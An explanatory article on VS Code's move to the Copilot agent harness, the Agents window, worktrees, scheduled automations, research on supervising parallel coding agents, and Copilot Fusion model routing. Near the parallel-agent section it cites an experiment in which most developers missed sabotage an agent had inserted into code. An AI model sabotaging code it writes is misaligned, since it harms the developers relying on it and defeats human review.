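Cloud sessions run on the Copilot harness. Since October 21, 2026, all new sessions in VS Code also run on it unless the user picks another harness. Microsoft plans to remove the Local harness, VS Code's older built-in harness, in February 2027.

### What a harness decides

The harness chooses a system prompt, or set of standing instructions, to suit the model. Some models work best with short instructions, while others need long, structured ones to stay on task. In May 2026, VS Code's harness used different system prompts even for models from the same company. According to Kasper, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 4.5 and Opus each had its own.

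The harness also chooses which tools to offer the model, and the list can change with every request. Some tools are only for certain models, users can switch tools off, and a custom agent (a role with its own instructions) may have only a few. In the failing date test example, a model without a terminal tool could still rewrite the function, but the developer would have to run `npm test`. When the model calls a tool, the harness applies the permission rules before sending the call to the machine where the tool runs, according to Microsoft's *Understand agent harnesses*.

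The prompt can also include the list of open editors and memory from earlier sessions. It grows as tool results accumulate, and summarizing old rounds is one way to shorten it. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes four more changes: cutting repetitive output, removing useless formatting, shortening instructions, and delivering finished background work without an extra call to fetch it. In spring 2026 GitHub (2026) also added deferred tool loading, which holds back tool definitions until the model needs them, and improved prompt caching, so the model doesn't have to process the same opening text again.

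These savings matter because providers charge by the token, the fragment of text that models read and write. Each new generation of models tends to use more tokens per task than the last, according to Microsoft's *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (2026). But trimming can remove the line of test output that explains a failure, so for most of these changes Microsoft checks, on test tasks and in experiments with real users, that the success rate doesn't fall.

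When a command fails, the model normally decides whether to try again, within the harness's limit on tool calls. In Autopilot mode, which GitHub released as a public preview in spring 2026, the agent approves its own actions, retries automatically after errors and works until the task is complete.

The name "Local" is misleading because a harness doesn't determine where the model runs. An agent on the Local harness can send its requests to a model on a remote server, and the Copilot, Claude and Codex harnesses can also work on the user's own computer. Choosing a Claude model in a Copilot session doesn't switch the session to the Claude harness.

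### How much the harness matters

VSC-Bench, the test suite Kasper describes, keeps the harness fixed and changes the model, as many benchmarks for coding agents do. The VS Code team built it to test work that public benchmarks cover poorly, such as using extensions, terminals and browsers, or handling several requests in a row. For each task, the test program opens VS Code in a container, sends the agent one or more prompts, and evaluates the code and how the agent used its tools.

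Kasper's chart summarizes 40 runs with eight combinations of model and reasoning effort. The "xhigh" effort level used more tokens than "high" but solved slightly fewer tasks. These results help the team choose default settings but don't show how much the harness contributes.

The team also benchmarks changes to the harness. If a pull request affects a system prompt or an important tool, a label on it starts an automated process that builds the changed version, runs the benchmark and posts a link to the results. The analysis stays in a private repository, so outsiders can't check it.

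In June 2026 GitHub published a comparison of agent harnesses running the same models. It tested Copilot CLI against Claude Code with two Claude models and against Codex CLI with two GPT models, on five benchmarks. All the agents had the same context size, medium reasoning effort and a two-hour limit. None had Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which connect agents to outside tools and data. Copilot CLI used fewer tokens in 18 of the 20 comparisons. It solved fewer tasks than its rival in six comparisons and at least as many in the other 14. GitHub regards the harnesses as equal on tasks solved, because the differences were no larger than those between repeated runs.

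GitHub has an interest in this result. On benchmarks with fewer than 100 tasks, it ran each combination five times and reported the best run, which raises all the scores but favours the harness whose scores vary most between runs. The result is for Copilot CLI in a terminal. VS Code gives the model additional tools and context, which can change both the cost and the success rate.

An independent test showed a similar pattern. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian technology institute imec, compares three harnesses, none of them Copilot, on 64 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming work. The researchers kept the harnesses' default settings and used two models on rented graphics processors (GPUs). The costs are for a full run of all 64 tasks.

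| Harness | Solved with Qwen3.8-27B | GPU cost | Solved with GLM-5.3-Flash | GPU cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 31 | $9.00 | 33 | $22.80 |
| Claude Code | 33 | $10.26 | 32 | $45.00 |
| Pi | 28 | $10.16 | 32 | $45.00 |

The largest gap in tasks solved is five, which chance could easily produce with only 64 tasks. Token use differs much more. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code sent 480 million tokens to the model and Codex sent 192 million, though they solved almost the same number of tasks. Pi's figures leave out runs in which agents got stuck repeating themselves until the four-hour limit, so its real token use could be higher.

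The strongest evidence that a harness can change the number of tasks solved comes from Visual Studio, the older development environment, which switched to the Copilot SDK in November. *Copilot in Visual Studio Just Got a Major Upgrade* (Abo Sheasha, 2026) compared the old and new versions of Copilot there on 157 tasks from real C# projects. A task counted as solved only if its failing tests passed and no other test broke. With the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the old version solved 103 tasks (66%) and the new one solved 124 (79%). If the tasks are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 13-point gap.

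That was the largest improvement among the models Microsoft tested, although the new version did better with all of them. Visual Studio's old harness is also a different program from VS Code's Local harness, so VS Code users can't assume the same gain. Together, the tests suggest that the choice between well-developed harnesses mostly affects cost, while replacing a weaker one can also affect whether the agent succeeds.

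### One harness for VS Code, the terminal and the Copilot app

The VS Code team created the Copilot harness by combining the Local harness with the one in Copilot CLI, according to the VS Code review of the year. It uses the Copilot SDK, a library that lets different programs run the same agent loop. Before the change, a developer who asked for the date repair in VS Code and then in a terminal was using two separately built agents. Now both requests go through the same core software, so an improvement to it can reach both programs.

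GitHub describes the result as "more consistent" behaviour. Users can write an instruction or define a custom agent once and use it in VS Code, Copilot CLI and the Copilot app. For example, a team could define a test-repair agent in the project's `.github/agents` folder and tell it never to delete a failing test. Personal custom agents go in `~/.copilot/agents`.

According to the VS Code guide to harnesses, products that share the software can still have different tools, models, permissions and customizations, and not all personal settings synchronize. The Copilot harness also lacks some of the built-in and extension tools that worked with Local.

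Victory's review promises that users can reuse their customizations across Copilot products "without modifications". That doesn't apply to everything users wrote for the Local harness. A German news site lists the main changes in KIberblick's *VS Code schaltet Local Harness im Februar ab* (2026):

| Customization for the Local harness | What happens in the move |
|---|---|
| Prompt files (saved requests) | The Copilot harness doesn't load them. VS Code can convert them into skills, which are reusable instructions for a kind of task, but the conversion drops their choice of agent, model and tools. |
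| Custom agents | They move to the new folders, and some tools have new names. For example, `runSubagent` becomes `task`. |
| Tool sets (named groups of tools) | Microsoft has deprecated them. The list of tools in a custom agent takes their place. |
| Hooks (commands that run at set points in an agent's work) | Users have to convert them by hand. |
| MCP servers | Prompts for user input and passwords saved in the editor don't carry over. |

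Losing the tool list matters most when the list restricted what the agent could do. If a prompt file gave the agent only tools for reading files, the converted skill lacks that limit, and the owner has to recreate it in a custom agent. VS Code has a Migrations section for these conversions, under the command `Chat: Open Customizations`. VS Code doesn't sync the old and new versions afterwards, so KIberblick relays Microsoft's advice to back up the files and try a pilot project first.

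Copilot CLI now comes with the VS Code setup. On Windows, the installer has an option for it, which is already ticked in GitHub's screenshot of the Insiders build. On macOS, users get it when they add VS Code to the path, the list of folders where the terminal looks for programs. On Linux, they run `copilot`. Users still need a Copilot account or another source of models.

On the day of the Universe releases, Microsoft announced a public preview of the harness in Foundry Agent Service, where companies build their own agents (Microsoft, 2026). Nopanen (2026) reported in *Microsoft Copilot harness across Foundry and Copilot Studio* that the harness in Copilot Studio had been renamed from "GitHub Copilot harness" to "Microsoft Copilot harness". Collier (2026) noted in *Microsoft Copilot harness in Foundry* that the SDK also used to have a GitHub name.

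### Claude and Codex in VS Code

Users can run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through harnesses other than Microsoft's. In November 2025, the VS Code team acknowledged in *A Unified Experience for all Coding Agents* (Microsoft, 2025) that Copilot was "not the only agent game in town". By the January 2026 release, GitHub (2026) listed Claude beside Copilot as an agent users could give work to. VS Code now shows the agents' sessions in one list, but each harness keeps its own agent loop, tools and commands.

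| | Copilot | Claude | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Copilot SDK | Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK | OpenAI's extension, or an experimental connection to the Agent Host |
| Setup | Default for new sessions | Available by default | User installs the extension or turns on a setting |
| Access to models | Copilot account; own keys are experimental | Copilot account or the user's own Claude key | With the Agent Host: Copilot Pro+ or a ChatGPT account, including a free one |

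The source of the model determines who charges for it. In a Claude session, for example, the user can choose a model through Copilot for one turn, which GitHub bills, and through an Anthropic key for the next, which Anthropic bills. Data handling also depends on the provider, so a company that has approved only one of these routes needs to check which one its developers have selected.

Project settings also depend on the harness. A Claude session uses the project's Claude configuration, and a hook written for Copilot may not work in that session. The two competitors' harnesses are unavailable when a company applies certain managed settings to Copilot.

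Users can hand an ongoing Local session, with its conversation history, to Copilot, Claude or Codex, but they can't hand off sessions from those three harnesses in the same way. An experimental feature groups chats from different harnesses in one session, but each new chat starts a separate conversation. Unless Microsoft adds another way to hand off conversations before February, users will lose this ability when Local is removed.

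### From default to deprecation in three weeks

To prepare for the change, Microsoft gave administrators a setting, `vscode.temporaryDefaultToLocalHarness`, to keep Local as their company's default. The setting came in version 1.142, released on October 14, according to Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.142*. A week later, version 1.143 made the Copilot harness the default for everyone else. GitHub announced the new default at Universe on October 28 but didn't mention a plan to remove Local.

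The plan became public on November 11. According to Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.146*, Local is "functionally frozen" for three months, so new features will go to the Copilot harness. In February 2027, Microsoft will remove both Local and the administrators' setting. KIberblick notes that Microsoft has given no exact day or version number. GitHub confirmed the plan in its changelog on November 16 and stressed that the change doesn't move anyone's files to the cloud.

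Brigit Murtaugh's *The Copilot harness: Building on a shared foundation*, which Microsoft published on November 18 to explain the decision, describes it as "guided by data and user feedback". The release notes give practical reasons. Besides running on the Agent Host, the Copilot harness enforces companies' permission and sandbox rules, which Local doesn't. Maintaining one harness also takes less work than two, particularly when each new model needs its own prompts and tests.

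The transition was more gradual in JetBrains editors, which compete with VS Code. In June, Microsoft (2026) began making the Copilot CLI harness the default in Copilot for JetBrains and warned that it might later deprecate the local harness there. GitHub's *Copilot harness generally available in Copilot for JetBrains* (2026) announced general availability in August. VS Code users had only three weeks between the new default and the deprecation, although many could have tried the Copilot harness earlier.

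Until February, users can still select Local in the editor's chat, unless their company forbids it. If it doesn't appear, they can turn on `chat.editor.localAgent.enabled` and turn off `chat.defaultToCopilotHarness` and `chat.editor.preferCopilotHarness`. To continue an old conversation on the new harness, they can open the conversation and choose Copilot in the Session Target menu. Switching may change the tools and permissions, so users should check them before asking for more edits.

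### Slow replies and missing review controls

Some users asked Microsoft to keep Local as an optional extension. In a GitHub issue that KIberblick summarizes, they complained that the Copilot harness was slower, lacked file-by-file review and didn't support their projects with several repositories. They also wanted stable support for their own keys and local models before Microsoft retired Local. The VS Code team replied that it would use the feedback to improve the Copilot harness but didn't address the request to keep Local.

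Microsoft had already traced some of the long waits to MCP servers that never finished loading their tools. A harness has to tell the model which tools are available, so one unresponsive server can hold up a reply even when the request doesn't involve it. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.143* says the team reduced these delays with the help of users' reports and was still working on speed. This explains only part of the complaint, since any slowness in the new harness for users without MCP servers must have another cause.

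The loss of the review controls was more visible. With controls for individual edits, a developer can keep the agent's repair of the date function and undo its rewrite of a correct function in the same file. Users of the Copilot harness told Microsoft that approving and rejecting edits in the editor had become difficult.

Version 1.143 restored part of this as an experiment. With `chat.editor.workingSet.enabled` turned on, a list of changed files appears above the chat box, and the user can click Keep for one file or all of them. The agent has already saved the edits to disk, so Keep only marks them as reviewed and removes the file from the list. The file returns if the agent changes it again.

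Microsoft said it would next add Undo for whole files, and then Keep and Undo for individual changes in the editor, but gave no dates. For now, in the Agents window, users can discard an agent's changes to a file in three ways. They can undo the changes from the last turn, undo those from the whole session while keeping their own edits, or return the file to its state when the branch began. All three options work on whole files, so the developer in the example would still have to separate the good change from the bad one by hand.

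### Own keys and local models

A user's own key is an access code from a model provider, which bills the user directly. The Local harness works with these keys and with models on the user's computer. The Copilot harness supports both, but only through experimental setups in VS Code, so users who depend on either stand to lose stable support in February.

Cost is one reason people want these options. *Using Local AI to Cut Copilot Usage-Based Billing Shock* (Visual Studio Magazine, 2026) describes an attempt to save credits by giving simpler coding chores to a local model after GitHub began charging for Copilot by usage on June 1. Privacy is another reason, and KIberblick expects the change to affect teams in Germany, Austria and Switzerland that avoid cloud models or GitHub accounts for data protection reasons. The timing is also awkward for companies, since GitHub had extended own-key support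 to Business and Enterprise plans only that spring.

The limitation probably comes from how VS Code connects to the harness, since GitHub wrote in its June comparison that the Copilot harness supported users' own keys for open-source and local models, along with more than 20 models from the major families. If so, Microsoft needs to make the connection through the Agent Host reliable enough to lose its experimental label, but doesn't need to redesign the agent loop.

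Users with an Anthropic key can instead use the Claude harness, and an experimental option lets them do so without signing in to GitHub. Those with a ChatGPT account can use the experimental Codex connection. Neither is a general replacement for people who run models with Ollama, a popular program for local models, or who work on a network with no internet access. Version 1.143 also introduced an experimental way to run Microsoft's MAI Code 1.1 Flash model on the user's device, but it doesn't let users run a model of their choice.

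Version 1.149 came out on December 2. The highlights in Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.149* include neither the missing review controls nor support for users' own keys. They do include a way to compare an agent's work with a different base branch, but this doesn't replace Undo for a single edit. The guide to harnesses still labels own-key support in Copilot sessions as experimental. A banner above the 1.149 notes repeats the February removal date, so Microsoft was keeping to its schedule even though these gaps apparently remained.

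Users who can't wait for a fix can stay in VS Code and use Cline, an extension with its own agent that works with their own keys and local models without Copilot. They would still have to move their instructions and tools to a new harness, and they would lose Copilot's ability to continue sessions on other devices.

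## Managing several agents in the Agents window

An agent can keep working after its window closes, so a developer can start one task, leave it running and start another. The Agents window in VS Code lets the developer follow several of these sessions at once.

In the VS Code review of the year, Victory traces the Agents window back to Agent HQ, the autumn 2025 collection of session tools in the editor window. GitHub's *Manage Copilot coding agent tasks in Visual Studio Code* (2025) describes an early addition, a task view that showed which cloud tasks were waiting for the user. In February 2026, VS Code (2026) announced an updated Agent Sessions view.

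The separate window came in April, first in the test build. Version 1.115 introduced a preview companion app in which developers could run sessions across several repositories, comment on the changes and create pull requests, according to daily.dev's *Visual Studio Code 1.115 introduces VS Code Agents app*. By mid-May, the Stable version included the Agents window as a preview. Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with the New Agents Window in VS Code 1.120* (2026) noted that users could switch between projects without opening a VS Code window for each.

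Over the summer, Microsoft made it quicker to start and follow many sessions. Until *Visual Studio Code 1.124*, users had to wait for one session to load before they could write the next request. The June releases placed sessions side by side and allowed several chats in one session, as GitHub (2026) announced in early July. The July releases let Copilot, Claude and Codex sessions use worktrees, according to GitHub (2026). At Universe, Victory presented the Agents window as a dedicated place to run sessions in parallel across projects and machines, follow their progress and review their changes.

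### How it differs from the editor window

The editor window shows one project's code, with the chat beside it. In the Agents window, the left side bar lists sessions from all projects, the conversation is in the middle, and the right side bar shows the selected session's files and changes. VS Code's *Use the Agents window* recommends the editor for working with an agent on code the user is writing or debugging, and the Agents window for assigning separate tasks to agents.

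Users can arrange several sessions in a grid, but only one is active at a time. A developer who loses track of which one is active can send a correction to the wrong agent or run a command in the wrong project, because terminal commands run in the active session's folder.

If the developer starts repairing the date function in the Agents window and then wants to use the debugger, they can select Open in Editor to open the project with the same session in the chat. Both windows are clients of the same Agent Host, so the agent doesn't restart, and the harness and working folder stay the same. Another button returns the developer to the Agents window. Sessions on the Local harness and those from OpenAI's Codex extension work only in the editor.

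Both windows can also open recent sessions from Copilot CLI, the Copilot app, Claude Code and Codex, according to the VS Code guide to managing sessions. Only one program at a time can write to a Codex chat, so the user has to quit the other program before sending a message.

### Keeping agents out of each other's files

Two sessions have separate conversations but don't automatically get their own copies of the files. If both agents work in the same folder, one can overwrite the other's edits or run the tests while the other is halfway through rewriting a function.

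To prevent this, the user selects New Worktree when starting a session. Git then creates another folder with the project's files and puts it on its own branch, a separate line of commits. Both folders belong to the same repository, so the user can merge the branches later. GitHub's *What are git worktrees, and why should I use them?* says worktrees are an old Git feature that most developers had never heard of, and attributes the new interest to people running many AI sessions at once.

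The other choice, Branch, lets the agent work in the user's current folder, including on changes the user hasn't committed. A new worktree contains only committed files, so it lacks files that Git ignores, such as installed libraries and local settings. The agent usually has to install the project's dependencies there before it can run a test. Dev Container sessions can't use new worktrees, and worktree sessions started from the editor's chat are still experimental.

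VS Code's *Delegate two tasks without mixing their changes* gives a procedure for two agents. Applied to the date repair and a clearer error message on a sign-up form, it works like this:

1. The developer commits any current work, runs the tests and creates a branch for the combined result. For each task, the developer writes down the expected outcome, the files the agent may edit and the tests that must pass.
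2. The developer starts two sessions, each in a new worktree based on that branch.
3. Each agent edits and tests in its own folder. The developer answers questions and corrects an agent that edits files outside its task.
4. The developer reviews each result separately, runs the tests in that worktree and commits the changes.
5. The developer merges the date repair into the combined branch and tests it there.
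6. The developer merges the form change and tests both tasks together.

Git reports a conflict if the two branches change the same lines in different ways, but it can't detect every clash. If the date repair changes the function's return format and the form still expects the old one, the merge succeeds but the program fails. The tests in each worktree would have passed, because neither worktree contained both changes. The guide therefore advises finishing any change that both tasks need before starting either.

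Worktrees don't separate databases or network ports, so two test runs can still interfere with each other. They also don't restrict what an agent can reach on the machine.

The Commit button in the Agents window also skips the repository's commit hooks, which are checks that Git normally runs before it records a change. The button for creating a pull request skips them too. Many teams use these hooks to catch formatting errors or passwords in the code, so developers who use either button have to run those checks themselves.

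An optional feature called agent merge watches a session's pull request and asks the agent to address review comments, fix failed checks and resolve conflicts. It can also merge the pull request or leave that to the user. Turning it on switches the session to Autopilot, with a second model approving low-risk actions, so the developer gives up some control when separate pieces of work are combined.

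Each worktree stores another copy of the project's files and often another set of libraries. At 500 MB each, the worktrees from ten finished sessions take up 5 GB of disk space. In October, version 1.143 added an experimental way to find and remove inactive worktrees. Users can also turn on a cleanup suggestion that appears when inactive worktrees take up at least 5 GiB or when 20 of them qualify for removal.

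Normal cleanup commits unfinished work to the session's branch before removing the worktree folder, so restoring the session brings the worktree back. Cleanup doesn't save ignored files, so an ignored settings file that exists only in that worktree is lost. The Force Remove option also discards uncommitted changes and can remove a worktree that another session is using.

### What remains after discarding changes

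The Agents window has three ways to discard an agent's changes to a file, and they differ in what remains afterward. Before version 1.143, users could discard only uncommitted changes there.

Suppose the developer creates a branch and adds a check for empty input to `dates.js`. The agent then edits the same file in two turns of one session. In the first turn it corrects the leap-year calculation, and in the second it changes the format of the date. The three edits are on different lines. Under the rules in Microsoft's notes for 1.143, discarding the file's changes has these results:

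| Set the developer discards | Developer's check for empty input | Agent's leap-year correction | Agent's format change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Turn Changes | Stays | Stays | Disappears |
| Session Changes | Stays | Disappears | Disappears |
| Branch Changes | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |

Discarding Branch Changes removes the developer's own work because it restores the file to its version from when the branch began. If the developer had already committed the check on that branch, it would still be removed from the file, but they could recover it from the Git history. The check would stay in the file only if it had been on the base branch before the new branch split off. If the branch had created `dates.js`, discarding Branch Changes would delete the file.

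The notes don't cover what happens when the developer and the agent have edited the same line, so it is safer to commit before discarding anything.

The editor window now gives developers finer control, with Keep and Undo buttons for individual edits in Copilot sessions, according to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*. The feature is experimental but on by default, so Microsoft has restored the controls users missed when the Copilot harness became the default. The highlights for version 1.149 don't mention them. The buttons cover only edits the agent made with its editing tools. If the agent changed a file through a terminal command, the developer has to find the change in the Source Control view. Undoing file edits also can't reverse a deployment or a change to a database.

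### Starting agents on a schedule

An automation is a saved prompt with settings that starts a new agent session on demand or on a schedule. VS Code has a separate feature, Send Later, for work that should happen only once. VS Code's *Create and manage agent automations* describes both.

| | When it runs | What it needs | Release label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local automation | On demand, hourly, daily, weekly or on a custom schedule | An awake computer with the agent available | None |
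| Cloud automation | On demand, daily, weekly or after an event such as a new label on an issue | An eligible private repository; the user's computer can be off | Preview |
| Send Later | Once, at a chosen time | An awake computer with the Agent Host running | Experimental, off by default |

GitHub launched cloud automations in June. Its announcement, *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026), suggests weekly release notes as one use. Custom schedules use cron, a compact notation from Unix systems. For example, `0 9,17 * * MON-FRI` means 9:00 and 17:00 on weekdays. The schedule `0 9 1 * MON` runs on the first of every month and on every Monday, though a user might expect it to run only when the first is a Monday.

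If the computer was asleep at the scheduled time, a local automation may run once to catch up, but it doesn't necessarily make up every missed run. An automation never runs two sessions at once. Users can give local automations an end date so that a temporary task doesn't keep using paid model time. Turning off automations in the VS Code settings only hides the cloud ones, which keep running on GitHub until the user disables them.

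Version 1.147 added Send Later in November. A developer can schedule a request for the agent to check a build ten minutes later, or write a follow-up in the evening to send the next morning. If the agent is busy at the scheduled time, the request waits in a queue and doesn't interrupt the current work.

### Canvases and Inbox mode

Some work, such as sorting a hundred bug reports, is awkward in a long conversation. For these tasks, an agent can build a canvas, which is an interactive panel like a board, checklist or form. GitHub's Jacklyn Carroll presents canvases as a way to see and handle information that doesn't fit a conversation well.

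The user and the agent work on the same data. For the bug reports, the developer could ask for a board with a column for each priority and move a report to "urgent" by hand. The agent could then read the new order, fix the first bug and move its card to "done". In the Copilot app, the user starts a canvas with `/create-canvas`, according to GitHub's *Working with Canvas Extensions*. For VS Code, Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* reproduces the announcement of an experimental option to pin canvases to the sidebar.

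Inbox mode, also experimental, sorts the list of sessions by whether they need the user's attention, so an agent that has asked a question doesn't get lost among others that are still working. According to its release notes, VS Code 1.147 adds a way to acknowledge a session that the user has seen but that isn't finished. An acknowledged session leaves the inbox until something new happens. Neither acknowledging nor dismissing a session stops its agent.

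### Can one developer direct several agents?

Victory writes that one developer can give several agents different problems, keep coding while they work, and review the results later. There is good evidence that developers can start and follow a few agents at once, but little evidence on how long the review takes or whether it is thorough enough.

For *ParallelPilot*, a Microsoft Research project, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people from their own organization who regularly ran several coding sessions in parallel. In the interviews, held in June 2026, eight said they usually ran three sessions at once. On average, participants estimated that parallel sessions made up 45% of their coding time. Half were research interns and all were experienced with working this way, so the figures don't represent developers in general.

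All 14 participants described extra work coordinating and watching the agents. Some discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer while they were busy with another. One had let agents work on overlapping parts of a repository and found that reconciling the results took longer than doing the tasks one after the other. Inbox mode and worktrees are meant to reduce these problems.

In August the researchers ran an experiment with 16 developers, 15 of whom rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced in parallel AI coding. Each developer worked on two small applications, with six tasks and 20 minutes for each. They used Copilot CLI or Copilot's chat as they liked on one application, and also had ParallelPilot on the other. ParallelPilot plans which tasks can run together, records what the agents do and shows which agents need attention. The researchers varied the order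 and which tool was paired with which application.

| Average per developer | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Feeling of control, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an agent, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Only the gains in the first three rows are statistically significant. Even without the tool, developers ran more than two agents at their busiest moment, which supports a modest version of Victory's claim. But because they could use parallel agents in both halves of the experiment, the experiment measures the value of better supervision tools and doesn't show that several agents are faster than one. ParallelPilot is also a different program from the Agents window, where users have to work out for themselves which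 tasks depend on each other.

Participants didn't have to review code, handle pull requests or merge anything, so the 63% rise in speed doesn't cover the last part of the job Victory describes. Some also felt they understood less of the work, and one said they ended up "not thinking as hard" with the tool.

Long and colleagues cite a blogger's estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, a person needs 3.5 to 10 minutes to read what one agent writes in a minute, and twice as long with two agents. The real ratio is probably lower because agents spend much of their time running commands and waiting for tests. Developers also skim, and in an experiment that Long and colleagues cite, 94% of more than 100 developers failed to notice sabotage that an agent had put into the code.

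Supervising an agent also involves more than reading the result. For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. The researchers identified seven kinds of work: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, giving the agent further instructions, fixing code by hand and updating reusable instructions. The study didn't focus on parallel agents, but a developer running three sessions may have to do all of this for each one.

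*One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a case study, also supports Victory. It follows one person who directed several agents in a large, regulated company with existing software. Long and colleagues report that four agents let the developer finish projects in half the time of working on one thing after another. We can't tell from a single case how much of that saving came from the agents rather than the developer or the choice of projects.

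Public data from GitHub show that parallel agent work is common. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026), 26,691 of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, or 79%, were open at the same time as another agent-written one. Several people may have managed these pull requests, so the figure doesn't measure how many agents each developer was directing.

Human reviewers seem to look at agents' work less often than at other people's. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026), among pull requests from contributors without special privileges, 82.7% of those written by people received an outside review, compared with 63.6% of those written by agents. The odds of a human review were still 64% lower for agents after the researchers accounted for the size of the change, the presence of tests and the popularity of the project. A pull request can therefore merge quickly because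 nobody reviewed it, so merge speed is a poor measure of the time parallel agents save.

Where people do review agents' work, their time can limit how much gets finished. According to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), each Copilot pull request already takes several human reviews, and review capacity is becoming the bottleneck. Better lists and alerts help developers notice sooner that an agent has finished, but they still need time to read what it wrote.

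## Comparing, choosing and combining models

A developer who can run several agents at once can also give them all the same task and keep the best result. VS Code now has four ways to settle which model does the work:

| | Who chooses the model | How many models work on the task | Release label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking by hand | The user, before sending the request | One | None |
| Compare Models | The user, after seeing the results | Several, each on the whole task | Preview |
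| Copilot Fusion | GitHub's software, for each prompt | One or more, depending on the effort level | Generally available |
| Model router | A decision model that follows the user's written rules | One | Experimental |

Users can choose a model by hand in the model picker, where they can also set its reasoning effort and context size, according to the VS Code review of the year. The choice of model has a large effect on the bill. GitHub's *How model pricing works* lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and GPT-6 Luna at 10 cents. In its Copilot Fusion announcement, GitHub (2026) quotes an AT&T engineer as saying that colleagues would pick a powerful model for a hard task and then forget to switch back.

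Switching models in the middle of a conversation also costs money. Text already in a model's cache is cheap to reuse, at a twentieth of the normal input price with Claude Opus 5.5, for example. A different model has to process the conversation from the start, so switching to a cheaper one can cost more than it saves if little work remains.

In June 2026, GitHub stopped letting users on the Free and Student plans choose a model themselves. Their only option is now Auto, which chooses one model for each request (GitHub, *Changes to model selection for Free and Student plans*, 2026).

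### Compare Models, from one prompt to a combined result

Compare Models arrived in version 1.143. Microsoft also calls it "Agent Bake-Off", according to the recap that Releasebot reproduces. It works only in the Agents window, and the notes for version 1.147 still label it a preview. With the date repair as the task, a comparison goes like this:

1. The developer writes the request once and chooses the repository, the base branch and how to isolate the attempts from each other. For each attempt, the developer also chooses a model and an effort level, say Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.
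2. Each model works through the whole task separately. If each attempt has its own worktree, the agents can't overwrite each other's edits.
3. The developer reviews the results side by side. One model may have changed a single line, while another has rewritten the function.
4. A judge, which is another model with the job of comparing the attempts, recommends one of them.
5. The developer keeps one attempt or chooses Synthesize, which has a model combine the best parts of several attempts into a new solution.

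The developer can also ask an agent in an ordinary chat to run the comparison. Since version 1.147, that comparison appears beneath the chat in the list of sessions, and the agent's answer links to the results. Hovering over a comparison shows its original settings, including the judge and the synthesizer, according to VS Code. Before that, users had to open each attempt to see which model and effort level had produced it.

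The attempts can use different harnesses as well as different models. That helps a developer who only wants the best repair, but it makes the result harder to interpret. If a Claude model on the Claude harness beats a GPT model on the Copilot harness, the reason could be either the model or the harness.

One comparison is also weak evidence about which model to use next time. The same model can solve a task on one run and fail on the next, so GitHub runs each configuration five times on its DeepSWE benchmark. A developer who wants to know which model generally works better would have to repeat the comparison on several typical tasks.

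### How Copilot Fusion divides the work

Copilot Fusion chooses models before the work starts and can revise the choice along the way. It began as HydraFusion, a research preview in Copilot CLI. On September 30, GitHub (2026) brought HydraFusion to the Copilot app and VS Code 1.140. If it didn't appear in the VS Code model picker, users could turn it on with the setting `chat.copilot.hydraFusion.enabled`. At Universe, GitHub merged it with Auto, renamed it Copilot Fusion and declared it generally available on all Copilot plans.

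Fusion appears in the picker beside the models, but it is software that sends work to them. For each prompt, it picks one of three patterns:

- **Single:** one model does the task.
- **Cascade:** a cheaper model makes a first attempt, and a judge model accepts it or passes the task to a stronger model, which starts afresh.
- **Critique:** one model writes a draft, another reviews it without being able to edit files, and the first model revises the draft if the reviewer asks for changes.

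The user sets only the effort level. In *GitHub Copilot Fusion*, Thornton (2026), an engineer who uses Fusion for most of his work, explains the levels using GitHub's documentation. Standard always gives the task to one model. High and Max can use several, but only when Fusion predicts that the extra calls will help. Fusion can use a different pattern for a follow-up prompt than for the first. It keeps the same main model throughout a conversation where possible, so that it can reuse cached text.

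If the developer asks Fusion High to fix the date function, a cheap model might make the edit and run `npm test`. The judge could then accept the fix, or reject it for mishandling leap years and pass the task to a stronger model.

GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* describes how the research version makes this choice. The software scores how much reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use a request needs, then looks for the least complex pattern that should meet the required quality. GitHub's researchers set the thresholds with beam search rather than by hand. This method keeps the most promising candidates at each step, and they used it to find a decision policy that did well on quality, cost and failures.

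The models that write code use the normal agent loop, with the usual permissions. Reviewers have no tools, so in the research version a critic could read a draft but couldn't run the tests. HydraFusion also used a critic from a different model family than the drafting model, a rule that GitHub's October announcement doesn't repeat. The announcement describes one critic, while the documentation that Thornton summarizes describes several working independently.

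GitHub has described the patterns but disclosed much less about how Fusion chooses between them. Neither the research post nor the October announcement gives the scores or thresholds, names the judge model, or reports how often each pattern runs or a cascade escalates. Without those details, a user can't predict what a prompt will cost. After a response, the user can hover over the effort label in the Copilot app to see which models were used.

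Administrators can also remove models from Fusion without blocking them elsewhere. If they remove the strongest models, their company's version of Fusion differs from the one in the published tests.

### What the tests of Fusion found

GitHub first tested HydraFusion against Claude Opus 5, with all models at medium reasoning effort. On TerminalBench 2.1, a set of terminal tasks, HydraFusion's solve rate was 4.9 percentage points higher and it cost an estimated 67% less. On DeepSWE, a set of difficult changes to large codebases, its solve rate was 1.5 points lower and it cost 36% less. On CheckpointBench, which GitHub built from real Copilot sessions, it scored 0.1 points lower and cost 65% less.

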